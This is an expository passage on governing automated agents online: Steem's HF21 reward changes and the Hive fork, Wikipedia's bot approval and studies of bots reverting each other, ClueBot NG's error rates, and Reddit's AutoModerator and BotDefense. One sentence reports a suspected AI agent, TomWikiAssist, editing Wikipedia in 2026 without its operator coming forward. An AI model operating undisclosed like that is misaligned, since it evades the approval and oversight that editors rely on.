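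The plan therefore depended on reformed abusers helping to reform others. Honest holders could concentrate their downvotes on a few abusers at a time until those abusers found honest voting more profitable. Trafalgar, who expected to be among those who switched, predicted that they would then use their own free downvotes against the remaining abusers.

### What supporters and critics predicted

Other supporters also expected people to respond to financial incentives. Ats-david, in *The Economic Theory of HF21's EIP* (2019), predicted that authors would use bid bots less and that some holders would take back the stake they had lent and choose for themselves which posts to vote for. One of the elected witnesses was more cautious in *Hardfork 21* (2019), preferring a different set of changes but seeing the package as a clear improvement on a platform that bid bots "pretty much" ruled.

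Critics doubted that cost was the main reason people avoided downvoting. In *SBI in an HF21 World* (2019), steembasicincome argued that a free downvote still carried a risk of revenge, and that the people most willing to take that risk would be those with a very secure reputation or none to lose. In a comment under the post, steembasicincome predicted that bid bots' share of the reward pool would rise from under 15% to over 20% within a year, because authors would need to buy votes to get past the low end of the new curve. Steembasicincome had an interest in the outcome, since the account ran a scheme that gave regular upvotes to people who signed up.

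*Seven different ways how HF21 could backfire* (2019) listed among the dangers a boom in bid bots, a rise in "flag wars" (feuds fought with downvotes), and a drop in commenting because the changes would cut payouts for small comments. One reader, josephsavage, replied that the bid-bot boom was 99.99% likely, the flag wars 95% and the loss of social interaction 15%.

### What changed after 27 August

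*Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of the rule change using regression discontinuity in time. This method fits one trend to the data before a change and another to the data after it, then measures the jump between them on the date of the change. If people had already been casting slightly fewer votes each week, that decline would be part of the trend, and only a sudden drop at the end of August would count as an effect of the new rules.

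Upvotes by bots and payments from users to bots both fell significantly. This is good evidence against the prediction of a bid-bot boom, at least in the period studied. Reciprocal downvoting rose, as critics had expected. Upvotes by humans also fell, along with the total number of posts and comments, an outcome josephsavage had given only a 15% chance.

Delegation to bots showed no statistically significant change, though this doesn't rule out a modest fall. Bots may have kept their delegators by paying them more. Smartsteem was already giving delegators all the money buyers paid for votes cast with the delegators' stake, and it planned to raise this to 110% using its other profits. Delegators may also have seen less reason to leave because a bot could now earn more from voter rewards even if it sold fewer votes.

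Li and colleagues attribute these effects to the downvote pool. Their method alone cannot establish this, because it measures the combined effect of everything that changed on the same day. The reward curve and the even split also took effect on 27 August, as did two other changes that Smartsteem lists. The reward pool's share of newly created STEEM fell from 75% to 65% to pay for a development fund, and the penalty for early votes ended after five minutes instead of fifteen.

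Payments to bots would probably have fallen even without more downvotes. Under the old split, a bidder could pay up to $75 for a $100 vote and break even. The new split reduced that limit to $50, and the smaller reward pool lowered it to about $43, 42% below the old limit. The downvote pool may have reduced payments further, but the study cannot show by how much.

The drop in posts and comments is just as hard to attribute. Li and colleagues suggest that people hesitated to post because they received more negative feedback. But the other changes severely cut the pay for posts with very few votes. Suppose such a post would have paid out $1 under the old rules, with 75 cents going to the author. Going by Jga's estimate of the curve's overall effect, the author would now get about 24 cents, roughly a third as much. Many people might have stopped writing because of the lower pay alone.

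The rise in reciprocal downvoting is the clearest sign of the downvote pool's effect, because no other change in the package reduced the voting power that users gave up to downvote.

The price of STEEM is another possible influence. *Which Came First, Price or Activity?* (Jeong, Jeong and Seo, 2024) found that past prices helped to predict how many people used Steemit each day. When the market was falling, the number of users also helped to predict the price, which suggests that the two declines reinforced each other. The trends that Li and colleagues fitted should mostly account for a gradual fall in price, but a sudden fall around the time of the rule change could be mistaken for its effect.

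A user commenting on ats-david's post pointed out that introducing the changes one at a time would make their effects easier to separate. ats-david wanted to delay the development fund for a few months to see what the other changes did. Steemit insisted on introducing all three parts of the proposal together. Trafalgar defended this by arguing that each measure had side effects that grew with its size, so three moderate measures would do less harm than one extreme one. That is a reasonable way to design a policy, but introducing the measures together left no way to tell which part worked.

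### The fight for Steem and the creation of Hive

Steemit said in its announcement of hard fork 21 that there was "very little interest in creating sister-forks" (rival versions of the blockchain) because witnesses answered to token holders. Less than seven months later, a large part of the community left to create a rival version.

In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain Tron, bought the company Steemit. The purchase included roughly a fifth of all STEEM, which the company had acquired when the blockchain began. Steemit had said it would not use these tokens to elect witnesses, but the sitting witnesses feared that Sun would, so they installed software that froze the tokens.

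On 2 March, the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex used STEEM that their customers had deposited to vote for a new set of witnesses who supported Justin Sun. Each account could vote for up to 30 witnesses, and its full stake counted for every one of them. A group with even slightly more stake than its opponents could therefore fill all 20 top positions. The new witnesses replaced the old ones and unfroze the company's tokens.

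Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after users protested, and the old witnesses won back some of their positions. Neither side then had the 17 witnesses needed to change the rules. On 20 March, opponents of the takeover launched Hive, a copy of Steem that kept most users' posts and balances but left out the company's tokens. In May, the witnesses who remained on Steem approved a hard fork that took more than 23 million STEEM, worth about $5 million, from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to opponents of the takeover.

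Stake-weighted voting had kept fake accounts from deciding the outcome, as its designers intended, but it did not stop exchanges from voting with their customers' tokens. Bid bots also vote with borrowed stake, but the owners of that stake choose to lend it, whereas the exchanges' customers had only deposited their tokens for trading or safekeeping. Hive later introduced a 30-day wait before newly locked tokens could count in witness elections, which makes a surprise takeover of this kind much harder.

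Evidence about vote selling after the split comes mainly from users' descriptions and is much weaker than Li and Palanisamy's count of payments. On Hive, open bid bots largely disappeared, and large holders downvoted people who tried to bring them back. On Steem, vote trading continued through services such as upvu, which voted for the posts of users who delegated stake to them. These users lent tokens in exchange for votes instead of sending money.

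*Steem Rewards Formulas Deep-dive* (2024), a user's study of the source code, shows that Steem still used the new curve and the even split. By then steemcurator01, an account that Steemit had set up to reward good posts, had about 13 million Steem Power and could add $159 to a post with one vote. A full-strength vote from someone with 5,874 Steem Power added less than 4 cents. One reader commented that they usually earned 3 to 5 Steem Power for a full-strength vote, but 16 to 20 when steemcurator01 later voted for the same post.

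## How Wikipedia approves bots, and whether its bots fight

English Wikipedia controls bots more tightly than Steemit, where anyone could run a bot and nobody could close its account. People can edit most Wikipedia articles without asking anyone, but they need permission before they let a bot edit, and any administrator (a volunteer with extra technical powers) can block a bot that malfunctions. Bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014. In 2017 two teams of researchers examined how often Wikipedia's bots undid each other's edits and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

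### From a request to the bot flag

On 14 February 2013, Adam Shoreland, an employee of Wikimedia Deutschland, asked to run a new task on a bot called Addbot. At the time, Wikipedia articles contained hidden lists of "interwiki" links to the same article in other languages. A new shared database, Wikidata, had begun to store these links in one place. Addbot would delete the copies from English articles once Wikidata had them. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) uses this request to show how approval works.

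Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a request for approval must state precisely what the bot will do. The operator also explains whether it will run automatically or under supervision, gives its editing rate, and links to discussions where other editors agreed the task was wanted. Operators should already be editors in good standing who have done similar work. The bot needs its own account, with a name that shows it is automated and a page that identifies the operator.

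The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers that dates from 2004, discusses the request in public, and any editor can object or ask questions. The group usually allows a short trial first. On Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*, 2008), one editor said trials typically ran for 50 or 100 edits. The operator has to review the trial edits and repair any mistakes. For a simple task by a trusted operator, the group can skip the trial. The request for Addbot's new task was Shoreland's 32nd for the bot, and the group approved it within two days.

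Once a new bot is approved, an editor who can change accounts' permissions gives it the "bot flag". The flag relaxes some of the software's limits and hides the bot's edits from the standard list of recent changes. Hiding them keeps thousands of routine edits from crowding out everyone else's, but it means fewer people will notice a mistake. The bot's trial takes place before it gets the flag, while its edits are still easy to see.

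Dalgali and Crowston, in *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*, compared the wording of 100 discussions to find out what persuades the group. Phrases such as "looks good" and "edits made" were common when the group approved a bot, and "can't cope" when it didn't. They conclude that usefulness matters. They found no common phrases about harmlessness, although it comes first in the policy's list of requirements. Wording is weak evidence of what reviewers care about. Operators write "edits made" when they report a finished trial, so the phrase may only show that bots that reach a trial usually pass. A reviewer who checks 50 trial edits for errors is also checking for harm, whether or not they use the word.

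Under the policy, an unsupervised bot should not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling or converting between British and American English, because its programmer cannot foresee every false positive. So neither of the two imaginary spelling bots that keep reversing each other's changes would normally get permission. Editors can make exceptions, notably for bots that remove vandalism, such as ClueBot NG, if they agree on an acceptable false positive rate.

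### The operator's duties and the stop button

Operators are responsible for everything their bots do, including repairing the damage after a malfunction. They must answer questions promptly and politely from their own accounts, not the bot's. A bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and non-urgent tasks should run slowly enough for people to review the edits. The policy describes the 20-edit limit as a generally accepted norm, so compliance depends largely on operators.

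If a bot causes serious trouble, other editors have several ways to stop it:

1. Many bots have a stop button on their user page, which editors should try first.
2. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, an editor can ask on the administrators' noticeboard for someone to block the bot. Administrators can also block a bot that has no approval or that goes beyond its approved task.
3. Anyone can ask for a new review of the bot's approval, which can end with extra conditions or the loss of permission.

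The Bot Approvals Group has no authority over the operator as a person. If an operator is rude or keeps ignoring complaints, editors handle it through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures.

The policy deals only partly with operators who leave. If a bot and its operator have both been inactive for two years, the bot loses its approval, and an operator who returns must apply again. This prevents a forgotten bot from restarting under old permission. The rule does not provide a replacement for a useful bot, and since operators are encouraged but not required to publish their code, a successor may have to write one from scratch.

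The system also assumes that bot operators come forward. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports on a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist in March 2026. The case is an early sign that operators of AI agents may not come forward.

### The incidents behind the rules

Mass-produced articles caused the first problems. From October 2002, a bot called rambot used US government data to create short articles about towns that Wikipedia did not yet cover. The German technology project reframe[Tech] cites rambot as the first example of the problems that made editors reconsider their rules. Today anyone who wants to use a program to create pages in bulk needs approval. The policy has no exact threshold, but editors have suggested "anything more than 25 or 50" pages.

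A dispute over signatures had a more lasting influence on how editors thought about bots. Wikipedia asks people to sign their comments on discussion pages, but many forget. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) describes how an editor called Hagerman wrote a bot to add the missing signatures. One member of the approvals group asked for a demonstration and technical details, then approved the bot about 24 hours later. Nobody else took part in the discussion.

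HagermanBot started on 3 December 2006, and complaints soon followed. Some were about errors in how it recognised unsigned comments, which Hagerman fixed. Others were about its intended behaviour. People had sometimes added other editors' signatures by hand, often days or weeks later, but the bot did it every time and almost at once, before some writers could sign for themselves. A trial of 50 edits would probably not have revealed this objection, because each edit was correct and the bot's speed and thoroughness were what annoyed people.

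Hagerman compromised by letting editors opt out. According to *The Lives of Bots*, the approvals group then refused newsletter bots until their operators had shown that they respected the wishes of people who didn't want the messages. One administrator thought that "bots ought to be better behaved than people". The current policy only encourages an opt-out. It also encourages operators to notify the editors a bot will affect, and includes a warning that agreement among a few people on a quiet page has often led to controversy later, as it did with HagermanBot.

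Editors also worried about speed. In the 2008 discussion on the policy's talk page, one complained of waking up to find that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. That is about eight a minute, well under today's norm of 20. The editor suggested a limit of five a minute for a bot's first 1,000 edits, and another replied that a trial of 50 or 100 edits made this unnecessary. Capping the total number of edits does limit the damage a new bot can do, even if nobody is watching, but it doesn't help with faults that appear after the trial.

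### Ten years of bots undoing bots

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied how often these approved, well-meaning bots conflicted with each other. They used every edit from the first ten years of 13 language editions, 2001 to 2010, and identified 1,549 bots. They measured conflict by reverts, which are edits that undo earlier edits. Software can find reverts in any language by computing a short fingerprint of each version of an article. If a new version has the same fingerprint as an old one, the latest edit has restored the old text and undone the changes made in between.

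On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human reverted other humans three times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia.

Bots make far more edits than people, so these averages do not show that bots were more prone to conflict. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits. The gap between Portuguese and German bots also disappeared once Tsvetkova and colleagues accounted for the number of edits each group made.

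The length of some exchanges was more surprising. When two bots reverted each other repeatedly, the typical gap between reverts was about a month. Human exchanges had typical gaps of two minutes, a day or a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues give two reasons for the bots' slow pace. Bots work systematically through large numbers of articles, whereas people use tools that alert them to changes on a few chosen pages. The policy also usually required bots to wait ten seconds between edits. At that rate, a bot with 259,000 pages to change would take about 30 days to return to the first. Two bots that took turns once a month would leave only 24 reverts in two years, which is easy to overlook.

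Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained interwiki links. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that these bots clashed because volunteers ran them independently, with no formal way to coordinate, and because the language editions had slightly different rules for naming articles. They concluded that bots interacted as unpredictably and inefficiently as humans. They expected the conflict to have ended by the time they published, since Wikidata had taken over the links in 2013. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, an interviewer told them that Wikipedia considered the conflict a minor problem.

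### How two correct bots revert each other

One of the pairs that the researchers mentioned to journalists was Xqbot and DarknessBot. Both bots repaired redirects, which are pages that forward readers from one title to another. Geiger and Halfaker looked up what the two bots had been doing on a page about relations between Japan and the United States. The article had three titles that differed only in punctuation:

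- A: "Japan-United States relations", with a hyphen
- B: "Japan–United States relations", with a longer dash
- C: "Japan – United States relations", with spaces around the longer dash.

When an editor renames an article, the old title becomes a redirect to the new one. If an editor later renames the article again, a reader who enters the oldest title has to pass through two redirects. The bots look for these chains and point the oldest title directly to the article.

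| Date | What a human editor did | What a bot did | Page A then led to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2008 | Moved the article from A to B | Nothing | B |
| February 2009 | Moved it from B to C | Xqbot updated page A | C |
| Later in 2009 | Moved it back from C to B | DarknessBot updated page A | B |

After the last step, page A had exactly the same text as before Xqbot's edit, which means that, by the standard definition, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. DarknessBot did the same on 24 other redirects to the article within a few minutes, so one title change produced 25 reverts.

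Neither bot had made a mistake. Both were running the same code, and either would have made the other's edit if it had reached the page first. Any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article, and even they may not have disagreed, because they were following a style guide that appears to have changed in the meantime.

Other routine work also produces reverts between bots. When an administrator locks a page for a week, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the week is over. On the page where editors and bots report suspected vandals, some bots add reports and others remove the ones an administrator has dealt with. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 reverts between bots on that page alone.

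### Sorting the reverts

To find out how typical such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected all reverts between bots in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016. They found 924,945, including 561,936 in articles. Half of the reverts in articles undid an edit that was at least 62 days old. In about 94% of cases, the reverted bot never responded with a revert on the same page.

That pattern already looked more like maintenance than fighting, but the timing and number of reverts were not enough to tell which it was. Geiger and Halfaker therefore turned to edit summaries, the short notes that accompany edits. English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative ones. They read through examples, found wording typical of a particular task, and used it to label every revert with a matching summary. They then checked a random sample of the edits and adjusted the wording if it had matched the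 wrong kind of revert. After many rounds they had more than 60 such wording patterns. The results for articles on English Wikipedia were as follows.

| Type of revert between bots | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Maintaining interwiki links | 49.4% |
| Repairing redirects | 45.2% |
| Other routine work, such as notices and categories | 2.6% |
| Fights that the researchers identified | 1.4% |
| Unclassified | 1.1% |
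| Other edits with "revert" in the summary | 0.4% |

Redirects and interwiki links made up 95.8% of the reverts across all seven editions. Geiger and Halfaker added together everything that was or might have been a fight and got an upper limit of 4% of reverts. Their best estimate was about 0.5%, which counts only possible fights in which the same two bots reverted each other more than once on a page and each revert came within 180 days. Reverts of other bots were at most 1% of bots' edits to articles, so fights accounted for no more than about one in 2,500 of those edits.

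Some of the fights were real, however. Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in an unnecessarily long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. The two developers had never disagreed about how the links should look, but their bots kept undoing each other's edits from April 2010 to October 2012, when somebody raised the problem on a discussion page and Mathbot's developer corrected the program.

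A fight in July 2016 was much faster. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of web pages to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT restored the deleted text, CyberBot II deleted it again, and the two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. CyberBot II's operator switched it off soon after hearing about the problem, fixed the bug and restarted the bot.

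Human error set off another exchange, between Cydebot and RussBot. Editors had decided to rename a category of video games, and an administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to change the page that held RussBot's instructions. Cydebot moved the articles to the new category, RussBot moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer, who was monitoring the bot, noticed and corrected the mistake.

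Only one of the cases that Geiger and Halfaker describe in detail involved a serious disagreement between people. Mathbot's lists included links to redirects, which some mathematics editors found useful but Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged. Other bots kept changing these links to follow the guidelines. The people involved argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words before agreeing to keep separate lists for the mathematicians.

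### What survives of each study

Tsvetkova and colleagues were right that bots often reverted each other, at long intervals and mostly over interwiki links. Their general warning is also sound, since the Mathbot case shows that two harmless programs can undo each other's work for two and a half years without anyone intending it. But the totals do not support their interpretation. Most of the reverts they counted as disagreement were probably routine updates, and the rise in reverts over the decade does not show that bots were failing to get along.

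Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that bots returned each other's reverts more often than people did, which seems to conflict with the 94% of reverts that received no response. The two studies appear to have counted differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time, apparently across all articles, whereas Geiger and Halfaker looked at one page at a time. Suppose Xqbot updates a redirect that DarknessBot had set, and a month later DarknessBot updates a different one that Xqbot had set. The bots have then reverted each other, but not on the same page.

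The English Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group had existed since 2004, and its public discussions gave bot owners a chance to object to each other's plans. The claim that Wikipedia had no formal way for bot owners to coordinate is therefore too strong for that edition. It is more reasonable for interwiki bots, which worked across many editions, each with its own rules and approval procedures.

Geiger and Halfaker's main result is more certain than their figure of 0.5%. Both were long-standing Wikipedia editors who had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, and Halfaker still did. That experience helped them interpret the edits, but it may also have inclined them to see the system as healthy. They published their data and code, which makes their work easier to check. They acknowledge that they probably missed some fights outside the English edition, where they had less experience.

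Their data also cover more years, including 2013, which Tsvetkova and colleagues' data do not. That year, bots such as Addbot removed huge numbers of old interwiki links, and each removal could count as routine maintenance. About 41% of all reverts between bots in English articles happened in 2013. Leaving that year out would raise the share of identified fights in the English edition from 1.4% to at most 2.3%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

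A bigger doubt is that Geiger and Halfaker treated all interwiki link work as free of conflict, when some of these bots may have disagreed about which articles matched. About 16,500 interwiki reverts belonged to back-and-forth exchanges on the same page within 180 days. If all of them were part of fights, the estimate of conflict would rise from 0.5% to about 3.5% of all reverts between bots in articles, and the great majority would still be maintenance.

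Geiger and Halfaker add that Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every fight they examined. This is encouraging, particularly because the researchers started from the edits rather than from complaints. But the Mathbot dispute took more than two years to resolve.

### Telling a fight from routine work

Automated agents can undo each other's work without being in conflict, so a log of their reverts is not enough to identify fights. Stricter counting rules do not solve this problem. Geiger and Halfaker's data contain about 30,600 reverts that were part of a back-and-forth exchange on one page and came within 180 days, but they classified only about 3,000 of these as possible fights.

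A more useful question is whether anything else changed between one revert and the next. Somebody had renamed the article before DarknessBot undid Xqbot's edit, and a page's lock had expired before a bot removed the lock notice. Nothing similar happened between Mathbot's and FrescoBot's reverts. Each bot reapplied its own rules, which were incompatible with the other's.

To use this test, an investigator needs to know what prompted each action. An agent's own description helps but can be wrong, so the investigator also has to compare a sample of the descriptions with the actual changes, as Geiger and Halfaker did. For example, while CyberBot II was deleting references, its edit summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources" because its operator had programmed that text.

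Counting reverts can also miss conflict altogether. The editors who objected to HagermanBot argued with its operator about what it should do, mostly in discussions that a search for bots reverting other bots would not find.

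## Automatic removal on Wikipedia and Reddit, and what happened when bots stopped

Most of the bot reverts on Wikipedia that looked like fights were routine updates to other bots' work. ClueBot NG, by contrast, reverts edits by people. It has removed vandalism, such as insults inserted into articles, from English Wikipedia since late 2010, usually within seconds and without human approval. On Reddit, a site made up of separate forums called subreddits, volunteer moderators use the program AutoModerator to remove unwanted posts. Defensive bots have also stopped running on both sites, for days or weeks at a time on Wikipedia and permanently on Reddit.

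### How ClueBot NG decides

ClueBot NG does not work from a list of forbidden words. Its developers trained it on a large set of edits that people had labelled as vandalism or as constructive. It handles each new edit in five steps:

1. It compares the article before and after the edit and turns the difference into numbers, such as how much text the edit deleted and how much of the new text is in capitals. It adds facts about the editor, such as how many edits they have made before.
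2. It examines the words. If a word is common in vandalism and rare in good edits, adding it makes the edit more suspicious. This part of the program is a Bayesian classifier, the same basic technique that many email spam filters use.
3. A neural network, a program that learns from examples how to weigh many inputs, combines all of this into a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the bot checks for exceptions. It spares established editors with few warnings, and it normally won't revert the same person on the same page twice in one day.
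5. It restores the earlier version of the article and leaves the editor a message with a link for reporting a mistake.

An editor who thinks the bot is wrong can report it and make the edit again. The bot will usually let the second attempt stand because of the once-a-day exception. A determined vandal can exploit this, but the exception keeps the bot out of the long exchanges that Mathbot and FrescoBot got into.

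The developers decide what share of good edits they are willing to revert by mistake, and the program calculates the threshold from labelled edits that it did not see in training. If this test set contains 10,000 good edits and the accepted false-positive rate is 0.1%, the bot may wrongly revert ten of them, so the program sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score among the good edits. Because this estimate rests on only ten mistakes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

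Editors and developers negotiated the acceptable rate of false positives. During ClueBot NG's trial in November 2010, one editor posted links to good-faith edits that the bot had reverted. Crispy1989, one of the developers, replied that false positives were "(essentially) inevitable". According to Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the rate was then 0.25%, which people had generally accepted in exchange for removing more than half of all vandalism. Crispy1989 added that most of the wrongly reverted edits were poor in some way, and that the baffling mistakes should almost disappear as the training set grew.

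That may be true of the baffling mistakes, but more training data would not reduce the total, because the program always sets the threshold so that the bot makes as many mistakes as the accepted rate allows. A better classifier catches more vandalism for the same number of mistakes. Reducing mistakes requires lowering the accepted rate, which the developers later cut to 0.1%.

### What a 0.1% error rate means

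According to its Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at its current setting and caught 55% at the old one. Suppose 5,000 of every 100,000 edits are vandalism and the other 95,000 are good.

| | Accepted rate of 0.1% | Accepted rate of 0.25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vandalism removed | 2,000 | 2,750 |
| Vandalism missed | 3,000 | 2,250 |
| Good edits wrongly reverted | 95 | about 238 |
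| Share of the bot's reverts that are wrong | 4.5% | 8% |

The bot reverts one good edit in a thousand, which is the risk for someone making a good edit. About one in 22 of its reverts is a mistake, and this is the relevant error rate for someone deciding whether to trust a revert.

The table also shows why a stricter setting was attractive. At 0.1%, the bot removes 21 pieces of vandalism for each good edit it wrongly reverts. Moving to 0.25% would remove another 750 pieces of vandalism but also about 143 more good edits, a ratio of only about five to one. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a piece of vandalism does before a person finds it, compared with the harm of a wrongful revert.

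The same setting performs worse when vandalism is rare. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would remove 400 of them and 99 good edits, so one revert in five would be wrong. According to the bot's page, it classifies more than 90% of edits correctly when the threshold is chosen for overall accuracy. That figure is not very informative by itself, because a bot that never reverted anything would be right 95% of the time in the example with 5,000 pieces of vandalism.

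Because the bot spares established editors, nearly all of the 95 wrongly reverted edits would come from newcomers and occasional contributors. If those people made 20,000 of the 95,000 good edits, about 0.5% of their good edits would be wrongly reverted, roughly five times the advertised rate.

There is some evidence that automatic rejection harmed newcomers. *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013) describes research led by Aaron Halfaker, which found that the share of newcomers with good intentions had not changed since 2006, but a growing share of these newcomers had an edit reverted in their first session. The research attributes the increase to both bots and tools such as Huggle, which show a person one suspicious edit after another and let them reject each with a click. ClueBot NG can't have started the trend, because it arrived four years later.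 Nobody sets an error rate for people using Huggle, so they can reject far more than one good edit in a thousand.

### When ClueBot NG stopped

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days to weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these unplanned outages to compare how quickly bad edits were removed with and without the bot.

The time it took to revert an edit almost doubled while the bot was down. A smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted at first, but other editors and programs eventually caught up. Geiger and Halfaker conclude that these editors and programs took over the bot's work but did it far more slowly.

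This is fairly strong evidence that the bot made a difference, because a server fault probably has nothing to do with how much vandalism arrives that week. But there were only four outages, and the doubling covers all reverts. ClueBot NG handled only some of those, so the delay probably increased much more for the crude vandalism it would have caught.

People could take over because they had never stopped removing vandalism themselves. *When the Levee Breaks* distinguishes between bots, people working unaided, and "cyborgs", its term for people using tools such as Huggle. If the bot catches 40% of the 5,000 pieces of vandalism in the example, people handle the other 3,000. During an outage they have to handle all 5,000, two thirds more than usual. If the bot caught 90%, they would normally handle only 500, and an outage would multiply their work by ten. Fewer people would probably be available,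 too, since people rarely watch for vandalism that a bot has already removed.

A cautious bot therefore keeps a group of people in practice, which is an advantage its catch rate doesn't measure. But the outages ended within weeks, before volunteers had much time to tire of the extra work or vandals to take advantage of the gap, so a permanent loss might have gone worse.

### AutoModerator's rules

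Chad Birch, a moderator of the subreddit r/gaming, wrote AutoModerator to help run it, and Reddit adopted the tool for the whole site in 2015. AutoModerator follows rules written by each subreddit's moderators and doesn't learn from examples. Each rule consists of conditions and an action. For example, a rule might apply to posts with "free tickets" in the title from accounts less than three days old. The action might be to remove the post, report it to the moderators, or hide it until one of them has reviewed it. The rule can also send the author an explanation.

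Posts flagged by AutoModerator or reported by users go into a list called the modqueue. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how moderators work through this queue and decide what to do with each item.

ClueBot NG and AutoModerator make different kinds of mistakes. ClueBot NG's errors are scattered, and even its developers may not be able to say why a particular edit scored 0.95. AutoModerator makes the same mistake every time a harmless post matches a rule, but a moderator can read the rule and fix it. Nobody sets AutoModerator's false-positive rate directly. It results from the rules, and moderators learn about it mostly from complaints.

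Responsibility is also easier to assign. The Wikipedia community has agreed in advance to tolerate ClueBot NG reverting some good edits. When AutoModerator removes a good post on Reddit, someone either wrote a bad rule or decided that the rule was worth having despite its mistakes.

### Work saved and work created

For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues spent over a year as Reddit moderators and interviewed 16 others. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), these moderators ran some of the most popular subreddits, such as r/politics and r/space, and all of them relied on AutoModerator.

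Reddit moderators rely on AutoModerator because of the volume of unwanted posts. Between March and October 2018, about 22% of all posts submitted to Reddit, or 17.4 million, were removed. AutoModerator catches every use of a word it has a rule for, and moderators don't have to read much of the abuse. People can also learn a subreddit's rules from its messages. Robert Peck, who moderated the picture forums r/pics and r/aww, told a magazine "I'd be lost without it". The program could not analyze the pictures, but he used it to catch spammers by the way they punctuated their titles.

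The new work came mainly from posts where context mattered. In 2016, for example, newspapers quoted a crude remark by Donald Trump about grabbing women. A rule against the offensive word would also remove serious discussion of the remark. The author would then have to ask a moderator to restore the post, and the moderator would have to read it anyway and also respond to an annoyed user.

AutoModerator rules also need upkeep. *ModSandbox* (2023), based on surveys and interviews with AutoModerator users, found that moderators still spent a lot of time checking that their rules worked as intended. They usually corrected errors by hand or rewrote a rule after it had caused trouble. *ModSandbox* proposes a tool that first tests a rule on existing posts and highlights those the rule is likely to get wrong. ClueBot NG's developers similarly test a threshold on labelled edits, but each subreddit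 would have to test its own rules.

Interviews with 16 moderators can show what kinds of work a bot creates, but not whether total work goes up or down. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* (2025) found that after subreddits adopted bots, volunteer moderators did 20.9% more policing, especially of rules that call for judgement. In larger communities they also gave more explanations and suggestions. Volunteers were more likely to stay on, which suggests that the extra work was not simply a burden. One plausible reason is that the bots took over the dull cases and left moderators with the ones that needed a person. But communities tend to adopt bots when they are growing, so it is hard to fully separate the effects of the bots from those of growth.

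Reddit reported that moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and that automated systems such as AutoModerator accounted for 68.6% of these removals. That is roughly 300,000 automated removals and 140,000 manual removals a day. The figures do not show how many of the automated removals were mistakes.

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which moderators disagreed about what to do, and almost half involved an automated decision. If about two thirds of all removals are automated, automated decisions are disputed less often than expected from their share of removals. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of subreddits, and the two-thirds figure, which is Reddit's, covers only removals. Automated decisions may be disputed less often simply because nobody checks most automated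 removals.

In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, a tool meant to reduce errors of context by using a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule written in ordinary English. More than 700 communities had tested it by then. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) says that Rules Hub and two related systems will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, though Reddit has promised not to change existing arrangements until the replacements are shown to work. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) says that Rules Hub is optional and that moderators choose whether it removes posts or only flags them.

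A language model should be able to tell a discussion of Trump's remark from an insult, but it may do less well where moderators disagree. Alipour and colleagues found that even the best language models struggled with such cases. They argue that better models would not help much because the cases are inherently harder to decide. Moderators who switched to a language model would also lose the main advantage of AutoModerator's rules, that anyone who can read them can predict what they will do.

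### BotDefense's shared ban list

AutoModerator works within one subreddit at a time, so a spammer banned from one can move to the next. In 2019 volunteers started BotDefense, a shared ban list. It began with 879 accounts, most of them merely annoying, but soon became mainly a defence against bots that farmed karma, Reddit's reputation score. Such a bot might copy a popular old post, collect the votes, and then use its respectable-looking account for spam or scams.

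Subreddits joined BotDefense by making it a moderator. Users and moderators submitted suspicious accounts, and its volunteers also wrote programs to find them, including one that looked for stolen posts. People reviewed accounts before or after the programs flagged them, and BotDefense banned listed accounts from all the subreddits it protected. By 2023 it served 3,650 subreddits and had listed 144,926 accounts.

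If each subreddit works alone, a bot caught by one can still earn money in all the others, but when 3,650 subreddits share a list, one detection can make the account useless in all of them. In the profitability condition, a detection anywhere raises q, the chance of removal, almost everywhere.

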